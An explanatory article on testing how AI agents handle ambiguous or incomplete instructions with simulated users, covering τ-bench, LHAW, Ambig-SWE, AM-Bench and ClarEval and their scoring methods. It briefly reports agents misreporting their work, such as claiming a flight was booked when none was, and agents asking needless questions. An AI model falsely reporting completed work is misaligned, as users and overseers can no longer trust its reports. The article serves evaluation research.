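# Evaluating how AI agents recover from ambiguous instructions, using simulated users

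## How a test with a simulated user works

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks in other software, such as searching a database, changing a booking or sending a message. People instruct agents in ordinary language and often leave things out. An agent that misreads an instruction can still recover by asking before it acts, changing course when the user corrects it, or undoing what it has already done. To measure how well agents recover, researchers need someone in the conversation who knows what the instruction meant. In most current tests, a second program, usually another language model, plays the person who gave the instruction. This simulated user answers or corrects the agent as it works.

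Suppose a user writes "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday" to an agent that manages a calendar. The calendar has a meeting with Sam Ortiz on Wednesday and one with Sam Weber on Thursday, and the user means Sam Weber. Moving a meeting emails its guests, so if the agent guesses wrong, Sam Ortiz immediately gets an email. The instruction is semantically ambiguous because it has two valid readings, each leading to a different complete result. Underspecification is a related fault, in which an instruction lacks information that anyone would need to do the task as intended. For example, "Book a meeting with Sam Weber" doesn't give a day.

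A test built on the request about Sam has four parts. The agent is the system under test. The environment is the software it acts on, here a calendar with two tools (functions the model can call), one for searching events and one for moving them. The simulated user has the full intention but states only part of it in the opening request. The grader, which may be ordinary code or another model, scores the finished run.

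The run begins when the simulated user sends its request. At each step, the agent either calls a tool or writes a message. A tool call reads or changes the environment and returns a result, after which the agent takes its next step. If the agent writes a message, the simulated user replies based on its hidden instruction and the conversation so far. This continues until the simulated user ends the conversation or the agent reaches its action limit, and then the grader evaluates the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, calls one such run a trial, its complete record the transcript, and the state it leaves in the environment the outcome. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

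### τ-bench as the model

Many later tests follow the version of this design in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The test comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and its agent serves either an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools. In the shop it has 15 tools, seven of which write to a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. GPT-4 plays the customer, using an instruction the agent can't see that describes who the customer is and what they want. GPT-4 sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

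In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages short. The agent is given none of this information at the start. It has to find her order, notice that the policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, calculate the savings ($54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange), tell her both amounts, and process only the return.

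The grader scores two checks as 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores to get the reward. The first check compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, so the return must be the only change. The second searches the agent's messages for the required information, here the two sums. The wording of the conversation can vary because the same request should lead to the same database however it is phrased. Yao and colleagues concede that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, because an agent could issue the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

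Such a check works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft task, read the transcript and rewrote the hidden instruction, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that rarely or never succeeded. The ambiguity they removed was about what the customer wants. The customer's first message still leaves out information, so τ-bench mainly measures whether an agent can collect information from a customer who already knows what they want. Yao and colleagues did not set out to write requests with two valid readings, like the one about Sam.

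Simulating a retail task cost only about 61 cents in 2024, with GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the customer. GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. The agent caused the other 36, most often by filling in a wrong detail or giving the customer wrong information. In about a fifth of its failures, the agent handled one of several requests and dropped the rest.

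Later benchmarks extended this design. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated user its own tools. In its telecom tasks, the customer has a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode or checking the status bar. Success fell by around 20 percentage points when agents had to guide a user instead of controlling every tool themselves, which gives a rough estimate of how much difficulty comes from the conversation rather than the reasoning. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, repaired faulty tasks in the older domains and added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 internal documents. By then, text agents with reasoning reached about 85% on the established kind of task, while the best model solved about a quarter of the banking tasks. *T1-Bench* (2026) keeps the basic arrangement, pairing a simulated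 customer, whose goals the designers fix in advance, with an agent that calls tools over a fixed dataset.

### Scoring repeated trials

An agent can succeed at a task on one trial and fail on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Yao and colleagues made the agent's sampling as predictable as possible and let the customer's wording vary. They reported pass@k, a measure already common in tests of code generation, which gives the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. They also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed.

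Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds three times, and take k = 2. Four trials make six possible pairs. In three of those pairs both trials succeeded, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, since only one trial failed, so pass@2 is 100%. In general, for n trials with c successes, and with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

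pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all tasks. Both measures equal the plain success rate at k = 1 and diverge as k increases. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three trials in a row, and about a 98% chance of passing at least one of the three. One success in three may be enough for a programmer, who can discard the bad drafts, but pass^k is the measure that matters to a customer whose flight could be wrongly cancelled on the first try.

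GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time.

In the meeting example, pass^k also helps to distinguish asking from lucky guessing. An agent that picks a Sam at random succeeds half the time, so over four trials its pass@4 is about 94% and its pass^4 about 6%. An agent that asks every time, and gets a clear answer, scores 100% on both. An agent that always picks the later meeting would also score 100% without asking, so the test needs a second version of the task that is identical except that the user means Sam Ortiz.

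### Three points at which an agent can recover

The agent's earliest chance to recover comes before it has changed anything, when it can ask the user for clarification, such as whether they meant Sam Ortiz on Wednesday or Sam Weber on Thursday. The user only has to send one short reply, but an agent that asks about everything soon becomes a nuisance. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for training and testing agents, describes a benchmark called UserBench, in which agents must clarify underspecified goals while the user's preferences emerge gradually.

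The next chance comes while the agent is working. It has opened the meeting with Sam Ortiz and is looking for a free hour on Friday when the user writes "Sam Weber, I mean". This is a correction, a user message that changes or fixes the agent's instructions or something it has done. No email has gone out, so the agent only has to change its plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle corrections by interrupting them partway through tasks on websites. It uses three kinds of message: an addition supplies a requirement missing from the first request, a revision replaces a mistaken requirement, and a retraction withdraws one.

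Once the agent has moved the wrong meeting, it can only repair the mistake, which means removing the effects of its action. It has to move Sam Ortiz's meeting back, which sends a second email, then move Sam Weber's and tell the user what happened. The agent can restore the calendar, but the first email stays in Sam Ortiz's inbox. The agent may also not notice the mistake, because the tool returns a success message whichever meeting it moves.

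Completing a task is poor evidence that an agent has repaired an earlier error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved the state of an environment right after an agent had made an error of its own, then had various agents continue from there. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, 84 of these continuations passed the task's own checks, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

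### Repair in conversation and in early dialogue systems

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used recordings of everyday talk to study how people deal with misunderstandings. They used "repair" for any handling of trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, which is broader than correction because it includes searching for a word or restarting a sentence that had no mistake in it. (In work on agents, "repair" has the narrower sense of undoing an action's effects.) They distinguished the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it, and found that the opportunities to start one come in a regular order. The speaker can start a repair during their own turn or just as it ends, the listener can start one in the next turn, with "Who?" or "You mean X?", and the speaker has another chance in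 the turn after that. Nearly all repairs start within these three turns. Listeners tend to hold back, and when they do step in, they mostly point out the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they plainly know the answer. An agent's clarifying question similarly identifies "Sam" as the trouble and leaves the fix to the user. But while a listener responds by speaking, an agent can make ten tool calls before its next message, and by then it may have changed the calendar based on the misunderstanding.

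Simulated users, too, are older than today's language models. According to *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, developers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, first used simulated users to assess systems before release and, from the late 1990s, also to train them. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that training by trial and error needs far more conversations than anyone had recorded. They wanted a simulated user to be consistent within one conversation and as varied as real callers across many. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues built one from a goal and a stack of things still to say. In their sample dialogue, the user wants a bar that serves beer, but the system assumes a wine bar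 and asks about prices. Because this conflicts with the user's goal, a denial goes on top of the stack. The user therefore says "No, beer please!" and answers the question about prices in the following turn. After training on simulated dialogues, the system talked with 40 people, and 145 of 160 conversations ended with the right venue. So a simulator with hand-set rules could prepare a system for real people, at least for finding bars, hotels and restaurants in a made-up town.

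### From a good score to good behaviour with people

A company that sees an agent's high score on such a test would like to conclude that the agent will also cope with unclear instructions from the company's own customers. That inference depends on four premises and fails if any of them is false.

1. The withheld information matters. Suppose the calendar held only one meeting with a Sam. An agent that never asks anything would then do as well as one that asks, and the score would carry no information about clarification.

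2. The simulated user supplies the information as people would. A simulated user that names Sam Weber unprompted in its second message makes the task easier than it would be with a busy person who replies "the usual one". Simulated users also make plain mistakes: Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% in τ-bench's retail domain and 16% in their telecom domain, where the mock phone limits what the user can do. Yao and colleagues suggest that some lapses are realistic, since real customers do not know the shop's rules either and the burden of coping falls on the agent. This defence holds only as far as the lapses resemble those of people, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, who had 451 people take the customer's part in τ-bench, found the simulated customers too cooperative.

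3. The grader credits the right runs. A correct final calendar fits an agent that asked, an agent that guessed luckily, and an agent that moved the wrong meeting and then moved it back with two stray emails behind it. Graders can err in the other direction as well. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the user better than the expected answer.

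4. The result holds for other simulators and other users. In the dialogue research of the 2000s, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, already complained that developers rarely tried out on real users what their systems had learned from simulated ones. The choice of simulator alone can move a score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that part and on 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

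## Removing information from a task and showing that it matters

A test of clarification works only if the agent needs the information that the simulated user holds back. Designers usually start from an existing task with a complete instruction and a working grader. They remove some information from the instruction and give it to the simulated user, so they already know the right answer. They still have to show that agents fail without the missing information, and that a sensible agent could tell something was missing.

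### Missing information and competing readings

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes semantic ambiguity, as in a request to move the meeting with "Sam" when there could be several Sams, from underspecification, as in a request to book a meeting with Sam Weber without naming a day. The distinction is less clear once an agent has tools. Calendar software accepts any free day, so an agent can pick Tuesday and complete the booking, which makes the missing day a choice between several readings of the request. Pu and colleagues say they study only underspecification, but one of their examples is "List top customers", which could mean top by revenue or by count. They also tell the model that writes their test requests to aim for wording an agent could reasonably read in several ways.

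*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into four levels of clarity. In its example of ordering from McDonald's on a phone, a Detailed request lists the steps in the app, and a Standard one gives the whole order (a Filet-O-Fish meal, a medium Coke Zero, no ice) without the steps. An Incomplete request is "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal", and an Ambiguous one is "Order a hamburger meal". The app would accept an order in either of the last two cases because it fills in a default drink, so both requests can be completed in several ways. They differ in how much they leave open, and Sun and colleagues concede that the boundary between them can be fluid.

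The agent may also be able to find a missing detail without asking. Suppose a user asks it to use the attendance file but doesn't give the file's name. If the folder holds only one attendance file, the agent can list the folder and carry on. If it holds one for April and one for May, the agent has to ask, even though the request is worded the same way.

The effect of missing information also depends on the agent's ability. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on vague descriptions of software bugs, with a simulated user who knew which files needed changing. The agents could also have found those files by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 67% of the bugs when it had obtained the file locations from the user and 61% when it had not. For the weaker DeepSeek-V2, the figures were 13% and 5%. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of bugs may differ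 in difficulty, but the figures suggest that missing the same information can reduce a weaker model's success rate by a larger proportion.

An agent can also fill a gap from memory. Given a vague report about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant web standards, guessed what was wrong and fixed it correctly. The bugs come from public projects, so a model may have seen some of the fixes in training. Whether information is missing therefore depends on the request, the environment and the agent together, so designers can't tell from the request alone and have to run agents on it.

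### How LHAW makes and checks a request

LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) is a procedure from Scale AI that turns a complete task into several versions with information missing, which Pu and colleagues call variants. It then runs agents on each variant to see how the missing information affects their performance.

First, a language model reads the complete instruction and marks the segments that someone could remove. It assigns each segment to one of four kinds: the goal (what to produce), a constraint (a rule or threshold), an input (where the data is) or context. It then gives each segment two scores, choosing from 0, 0.5 and 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The two scores combine into a priority:

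priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file has criticality 1 and guessability 0, so its priority is 1. An input file also has criticality 1, but the agent could find it by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 0.5. Anything with an obvious default has guessability 1 and priority 0, however critical it is. These scores are only a model's predictions, and the procedure uses them to choose which segments to try.

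Next, a model removes one or more segments from the instruction by deleting them or by replacing them with vague or generic wording. One task asks the agent to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and to centre all values horizontally. Deleting both details leaves "Change the background color of top-header cells" and the odd request to make sure that all values "are in their cells". Vague wording replaces the colour with "a specific shade of blue", and generic wording replaces it with "an appropriate color".

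Vague wording was the hardest for the agent when Pu and colleagues tried all three methods on tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm. The agent, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 30% of the variants with deleted text at least once in three trials, 28% of the generic variants and 19% of the vague ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads the agent to make a wrong assumption confidently, while a deletion may leave a gap that it notices. The final benchmark uses only deletion, so it may understate how often agents misread the vague requests that people write.

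In the last step, agents attempt each variant several times, usually three. After each attempt, the grader records which of the task's intermediate goals the agent met, and this record is the attempt's end state. The results sort the variants into four classes:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, and the end states differ.
- Benign: every attempt succeeds with the same end state, so the agent could do without the missing text.
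- New task: every attempt fails with the same end state, and a model acting as judge finds that the agent completed the task as now worded.

The last class, new tasks, is for variants in which the test itself is wrong. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", cut to "Find me all users". An agent given the short version returns every user, as requested, but the grader still expects the younger group and marks the run as a failure. Nothing in the short request hints at an age limit, so a sensible agent has no reason to ask about one. Keeping such a variant in the benchmark would penalize agents for following instructions. In the trials, 146 of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. The other 18 were discarded as new tasks.

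An agent that solves a variant one time in five will fail all three attempts about half the time, so some variants labeled outcome-critical are merely hard. The labels also depend on which agent ran the trials. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to large codebases, GPT-5.2 without a user solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all 69 others. The definitions would produce exactly this pattern if GPT-5.2's own runs had set the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also without a user, solved 45% of the same 31 variants. GPT-5.2 solved 71% of these variants when it could ask questions, but some of that gain may have come from trying again.

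### What agents lost and what they recovered

The finished benchmark has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. MCP-Atlas tests agents on tools from many services, and its results are the easiest to interpret because each of its variants comes from a different task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3).

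| Model | Complete request | Cut request | Cut request, agent can ask | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 43% |

The last column divides the points the model gained by asking by the points it had lost. For Claude Opus 4.5, this is (78 − 47) / (100 − 47) = 31/53, or about 58%. For Gemini 3 Pro, Pu and colleagues report a gain of 26 points in one place and 31 in another; the table uses 26. Newer models have superseded all five, so the figures are more useful for illustrating how the test works than for judging what agents can do now.

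The three scores of 100 arise because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. This ensures that a model doesn't fail on the cut request simply because the task is beyond it. But a model that solved a task once in three attempts might fail it on a fresh set of three, so the cut probably caused slightly less of the drop than the table suggests.

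The designers also chose the mix of classes. For MCP-Atlas, they wrote 666 variants and sampled 100 to get 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Without a user, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14%, 73% and 90% of these, respectively, or 47% overall. With 20 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 50 benign variants, the same solve rates would average about 70%, and the drop would shrink from 53 points to 30. The average drop therefore partly depends on the chosen mix and can't serve as an estimate of how much unclear requests reduce success in everyday use. The share recovered is steadier, at 58% under the first mix and about 57% under the second.

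When they could ask questions, most models also did better with more information missing. With one segment removed, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 61% to 74%. With two removed, it raised the score from 39% to 81%. Three of the other four models also ended higher with two segments missing, though some of the differences were tiny. Pu and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the user having more to tell. Larger omissions may also be easier to notice, which would fit the results for deleted and vague wording.

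Asking helped much less on TheAgentCompany, where no model gained more than about 7 points. The gains also don't come from the user's answers alone. Pu and colleagues warned the agents that could ask questions that the task might lack critical information and that the grader would look for exact answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet the average share of intermediate goals it met was 7 points higher in the runs where it could ask, which must be due to the warning or chance.

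### What a question costs

Questions interrupt the user and delay the work, so Pu and colleagues report gain per question, the rise in a model's score divided by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its runs. It gained 32 points from nearly 500 questions in 300 runs, or 0.07 points per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 32 points but asked only 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question.

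The Gemini models asked less often, and their rates varied by benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 63% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, 18% on TheAgentCompany and 12% on SWE-Bench Pro. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.24 per question, the highest of any model on any of the three benchmarks, compared with 0.04 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 gained more from asking overall (6.5 points against 4.8) and solved more of the variants. A high gain per question can mean that a model asks good questions, or that it asks a few easy ones and leaves the rest of the work unsolved.

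The gain per question also favours agents that ask inconsistently. Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, while the count of questions covers all three attempts. Suppose an agent must ask one question to solve a task. An agent that asks it in every attempt succeeds three times, and one that asks it in only one attempt succeeds once. Both get the same pass@3, but the second agent's gain per question is three times as high. A user would prefer the first agent. Dividing the gain in average success by the number of questions would remove this distortion.

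Pu and colleagues also varied how burdensome an interruption seemed by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of three descriptions of the user. They measured its progress on MCP-Atlas by the share of intermediate goals it met.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor who is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Someone working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
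| A busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the busy executive 124 questions, fewer than half as many as it asked the supervisor, and kept about two thirds of the gain. Those questions added about 0.13 points each, while the 142 extra questions it asked the supervisor added only 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each. The agent seems to have dropped its less useful questions first. How often it asked also depended on the task, ranging from about once per run for outcome-critical tasks with the supervisor to about once in five runs for benign tasks with the executive. However, the descriptions changed only what the agent believed about the user. The score did not penalize interruptions, and Pu and colleagues leave the question of how to weigh a user's time to later work.

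### Asking too much and asking too little

An agent over-asks when it requests information it already has or could find, and under-asks when it proceeds without information it needs. Pu and colleagues used a model to judge the runs that contained a question, and it found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs, 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Under-asking varied less, from 21% for GPT-5.2 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures exclude runs in which the agent asked nothing, the clearest form of under-asking, so they make models that seldom ask look better than they should.

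To catch over-asking properly, a test also needs requests with nothing missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took theirs from SWE-Bench Verified, using 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. They then had GPT-4o condense each issue into a short summary meant to be too vague to act on. They gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns.

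The agents were also given three levels of encouragement to ask questions. The mildest told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that its success depended on having every detail. Under the mildest wording, Claude Sonnet 4 asked needless questions on 8% of the full issues and failed to ask on 44% of the summaries. Under the strongest, those rates fell to 3% and 18%. Under the middle wording, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 95% of the full issues and 91% of the summaries, so whether it asked hardly depended on whether details were missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording.

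These failures are more striking because the summaries left out a great deal. Unclear issues written by real users contain more code, error messages and links than the summaries do. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test on those issues because nobody has written complete versions of them. Without a complete version, a simulated user has nothing to reveal, and there is no way to tell whether asking helped.

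In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked roughly four questions, mostly about information they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

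Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, treats asking as a yes-or-no decision on a set of tasks of which half lack information. Precision is the share of the agent's requests for clarification that it made on tasks with something missing. Recall is the share of tasks with something missing on which it asked. Matsnev combines them into a single score, F1:

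F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can hide over-asking, so a fair report of clarification has to give the rates of both unnecessary questions and missed ones. An agent that asks on every task has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Under the mildest wording, Claude Sonnet 4's rates in Ambig-SWE give a precision of about 0.88, a recall of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.68. The two F1 scores are nearly equal, although the first agent interrupts every user and Claude Sonnet 4 seldom asks without cause.

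To improve agents' judgment about when to ask, Matsnev has the agent report two numbers at each step, its confidence in its next action and its doubt about whether the request is complete. The agent asks only when its doubt about the request passes a threshold. For example, it should ask if the user never gave a shirt size, but not if it is only unsure which of many similar shirts to choose. Averaged over five models on one set of simulated household tasks, this raised F1 by 73% over a method that asked for a single confidence figure.

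On phones, the agents mostly asked too few questions. AmbiBench has 240 tasks in 25 apps, designed so that an agent can't succeed by accepting defaults. If an app's default drink is Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero. AutoGLM, an agent that can't ask questions, completed 65% of the Detailed tasks and none of the Ambiguous ones. Fairy, which can ask, completed 26% of the Incomplete tasks. Sun and colleagues then turned off Fairy's ability to ask and reran the Incomplete tasks it had completed. It failed all of them. Even Fairy obtained only about 18% of the missing details by asking, and an agent built on Qwen3-VL obtained about 2%. These agents, like those in Ambig-SWE, use models that developers have since replaced.

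### Newer models and the software that runs them

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five more recent models: two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3. It ran each model in four harnesses, which are the programs that decide what the model sees and carry out its tool calls. Each of the 48 tasks has a complete request and six unclear ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal says only where the file is. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

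The newer models still rarely asked questions. The table gives averages over all models and harnesses. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and followed its original rules.

| Request | Runs that succeeded | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 11.7% |
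| Missing context | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraint | 0.0% | 4.9% |

For goals and context, the agents asked more often when the information was missing than when it was vague, which agrees with what Pu and colleagues suggest about deletion. Pu and colleagues warned their agents that something might be missing, but the sample requests Huang and colleagues print don't mention asking. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between these rates and those on MCP-Atlas.

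How often agents asked questions depended at least as much on the harness as on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 27% of runs with unclear requests, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. Unclear requests also changed how the models ranked. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on complete requests but came fourth and fifth on unclear ones, where DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 25%. A company can't assume that the best agent for clear instructions will also be the best for vague ones, or that a model will ask as often in a different harness.

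AM-Bench has no simulated user to answer agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much answers would have helped. They replace the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. Success with a missing goal would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, which recovers 38% of the loss from removing the goal. With missing context, agents would recover about 17% of the loss. These estimates are probably too high because they assume that one question gets the agent all the information it needs.

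The score of zero for missing constraints reflects the test's design more than the agents' ability. In one task, the agent must find three times for a customer meeting. The complete request forbids it to open certain private files, and the tool descriptions warn that the files contain protected information. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any material that "appears useful". The grader still fails a run if the agent opens the files. This is similar to shortening the request for all users aged 18 to 34 to one for all users. The agents finished the work in 77.5% of the runs with missing constraints, but had not been told of the rule they had broken. The judge in LHAW would probably have discarded many of these variants as new tasks. Excluding the missing-constraint condition raises average success on AM-Bench's unclear requests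 from 19.7% to 23.7%.

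## What the simulated user knows and when it tells

The AM-Bench estimates assume that one question gets the agent everything it needs. Whether it does depends on the release policy, which is the rule for what the simulated user reveals and when. Two benchmarks that cut the same words from the same task can produce different scores because one simulated user answers a vague question in full and the other waits for a precise one.

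### Four release policies

In this example, a user asks to move the meeting with Sam to Friday without saying that they mean Sam Weber or that the meeting can't start before 2 p.m. The table shows how four simulated users might reply to each of two opening questions.

| Release policy | "Which Sam do you mean?" | "Is there anything else I should know?" |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | "Sam Weber." | "I have no specific requirements." |
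| Model restricted to the withheld items | "Weber, the one on Thursday." | "Ask me something more specific." |
| Model with a persona | "Whichever is easier to move, I suppose." | "Not that I can think of." |
| Model with the whole specification | "Sam Weber, and nothing before two, please." | "Yes, I'm not free until two." |

The lookup table stores a fixed answer for each expected question and a stock reply for everything else. The restricted model has a similar list, but it interprets the question and words the answer itself. A persona is a character description in the model's instructions that can make the simulated user vague, impatient or mistaken. A model with the whole specification, such as the customer in τ-bench, can answer any question about the task and may volunteer details piece by piece. If it volunteers them earlier than a person would, which is called front-loading, the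 agent gets credit for information it never asked for.

### Fixed answers from a lookup table

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used lookup tables to test coding agents on 2,250 unclear requests. They had GPT-4o write three versions of each of 750 programming problems: one without the goal, one without some of the constraints, and one with vague words in place of precise terms. For example, "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" becomes "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'".

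GPT-4o then compared each unclear version with the original and listed the missing information as pairs of a trigger, such as "Sort Order", and a response, such as "Sort in descending order". During the test, a program looks for the triggers in the agent's question and returns the matching response. If it finds none, the simulated user replies that it has no specific requirements and that the agent should follow best practices. The conversation ends when the agent writes its code, or after five turns.

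That stock reply misleads an agent that has asked a good question in unexpected words, because the agent hears that the user has no requirement when there is one. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether the agent had asked for the missing information in each of 200 turns from the logs of two strong agents. GPT-4o judged that it had in 89 turns. The triggers caught 84 of these and missed 5, and they also fired on 2 of the 111 turns that GPT-4o rejected. The misses typically came from unusual wording, such as "data hygiene" instead of the scripted "null values".

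Li and colleagues report the misses as 2.5% of all turns, but they are 5.6% of good questions, which is the more relevant rate for an agent. The true rate could be higher for agents with less conventional phrasing, since both agents in the sample were among the best performers and the judge was the same model that helped write the scripts.

ClarEval also scores how quickly the agent gets its answers. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, on average at turn 1.5, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, at turn 2.4. The average turn is misleading by itself because it covers only the details that the agent did recover. Aider-GPT5 looks quick at 1.6, but it recovered only 40% of them. Li and colleagues combine the two in a measure called efficiency-adjusted recall (EAR). If a request is missing n details and the agent recovers some of them at turns t, then

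EAR = (1/n) × Σ 1 / log₂(t + 1)

where the sum runs over the recovered details. A detail counts fully at turn 1, 0.63 at turn 2 and 0.5 at turn 3, and a detail the agent never recovers counts as zero. GPT5-Coder leads with about 0.72. Li and colleagues attribute its lead to putting several questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one question, wait for the answer and only then notice the next gap.

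### A model that answers only about the withheld items

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, wanted a simulated user that could understand unexpected wording without taking over the conversation. They rewrote tasks from AppWorld's simulated apps so that each one requires something from the user. The simulated user is a language model with a list of question-and-answer pairs. Before it replies, it has to name the pair that matches the agent's question, and it then gives the stored answer in its own words. If no pair matches, it tells the agent to work it out itself or ask something else.

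Naming the pair also lets a grading program check whether the agent asked every expected question. A run succeeds only if the agent asked them all and the apps end up in the right state. Some pairs cover questions the agent has no reason to ask. For example, if the agent is told to buy a coffee maker within a price limit and asks for approval of one under the limit, the simulated user replies that it doesn't need approval.

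Besides missing information, the 516 tasks include requests that can't be met as stated, where the right response is to say so. One user asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist, and supplies the correct address only when the agent reports the problem. Another asks for an alarm four days before a flight, but that time has already passed. Other tasks call for confirmation. A user who is buying things for a forgetful brother asks the agent to check with them before proceeding if the brother's payment doesn't match the total. When the agent reports a mismatch, the user finds out that the brother left an item off his list. Because the request states when to confirm, the task tests whether the agent notices that the condition holds, not whether it can judge for itself that an action is risky enough to need approval.

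A fixed list can include mistakes. In one task, the agent asks which orders to return and the user says the last 32, although the account has fewer than 32 orders. The user gives the right number, four, only after the agent points this out. Every agent that asks faces the same mistake, which would be hard to guarantee if the model playing the user made up its own mistakes.

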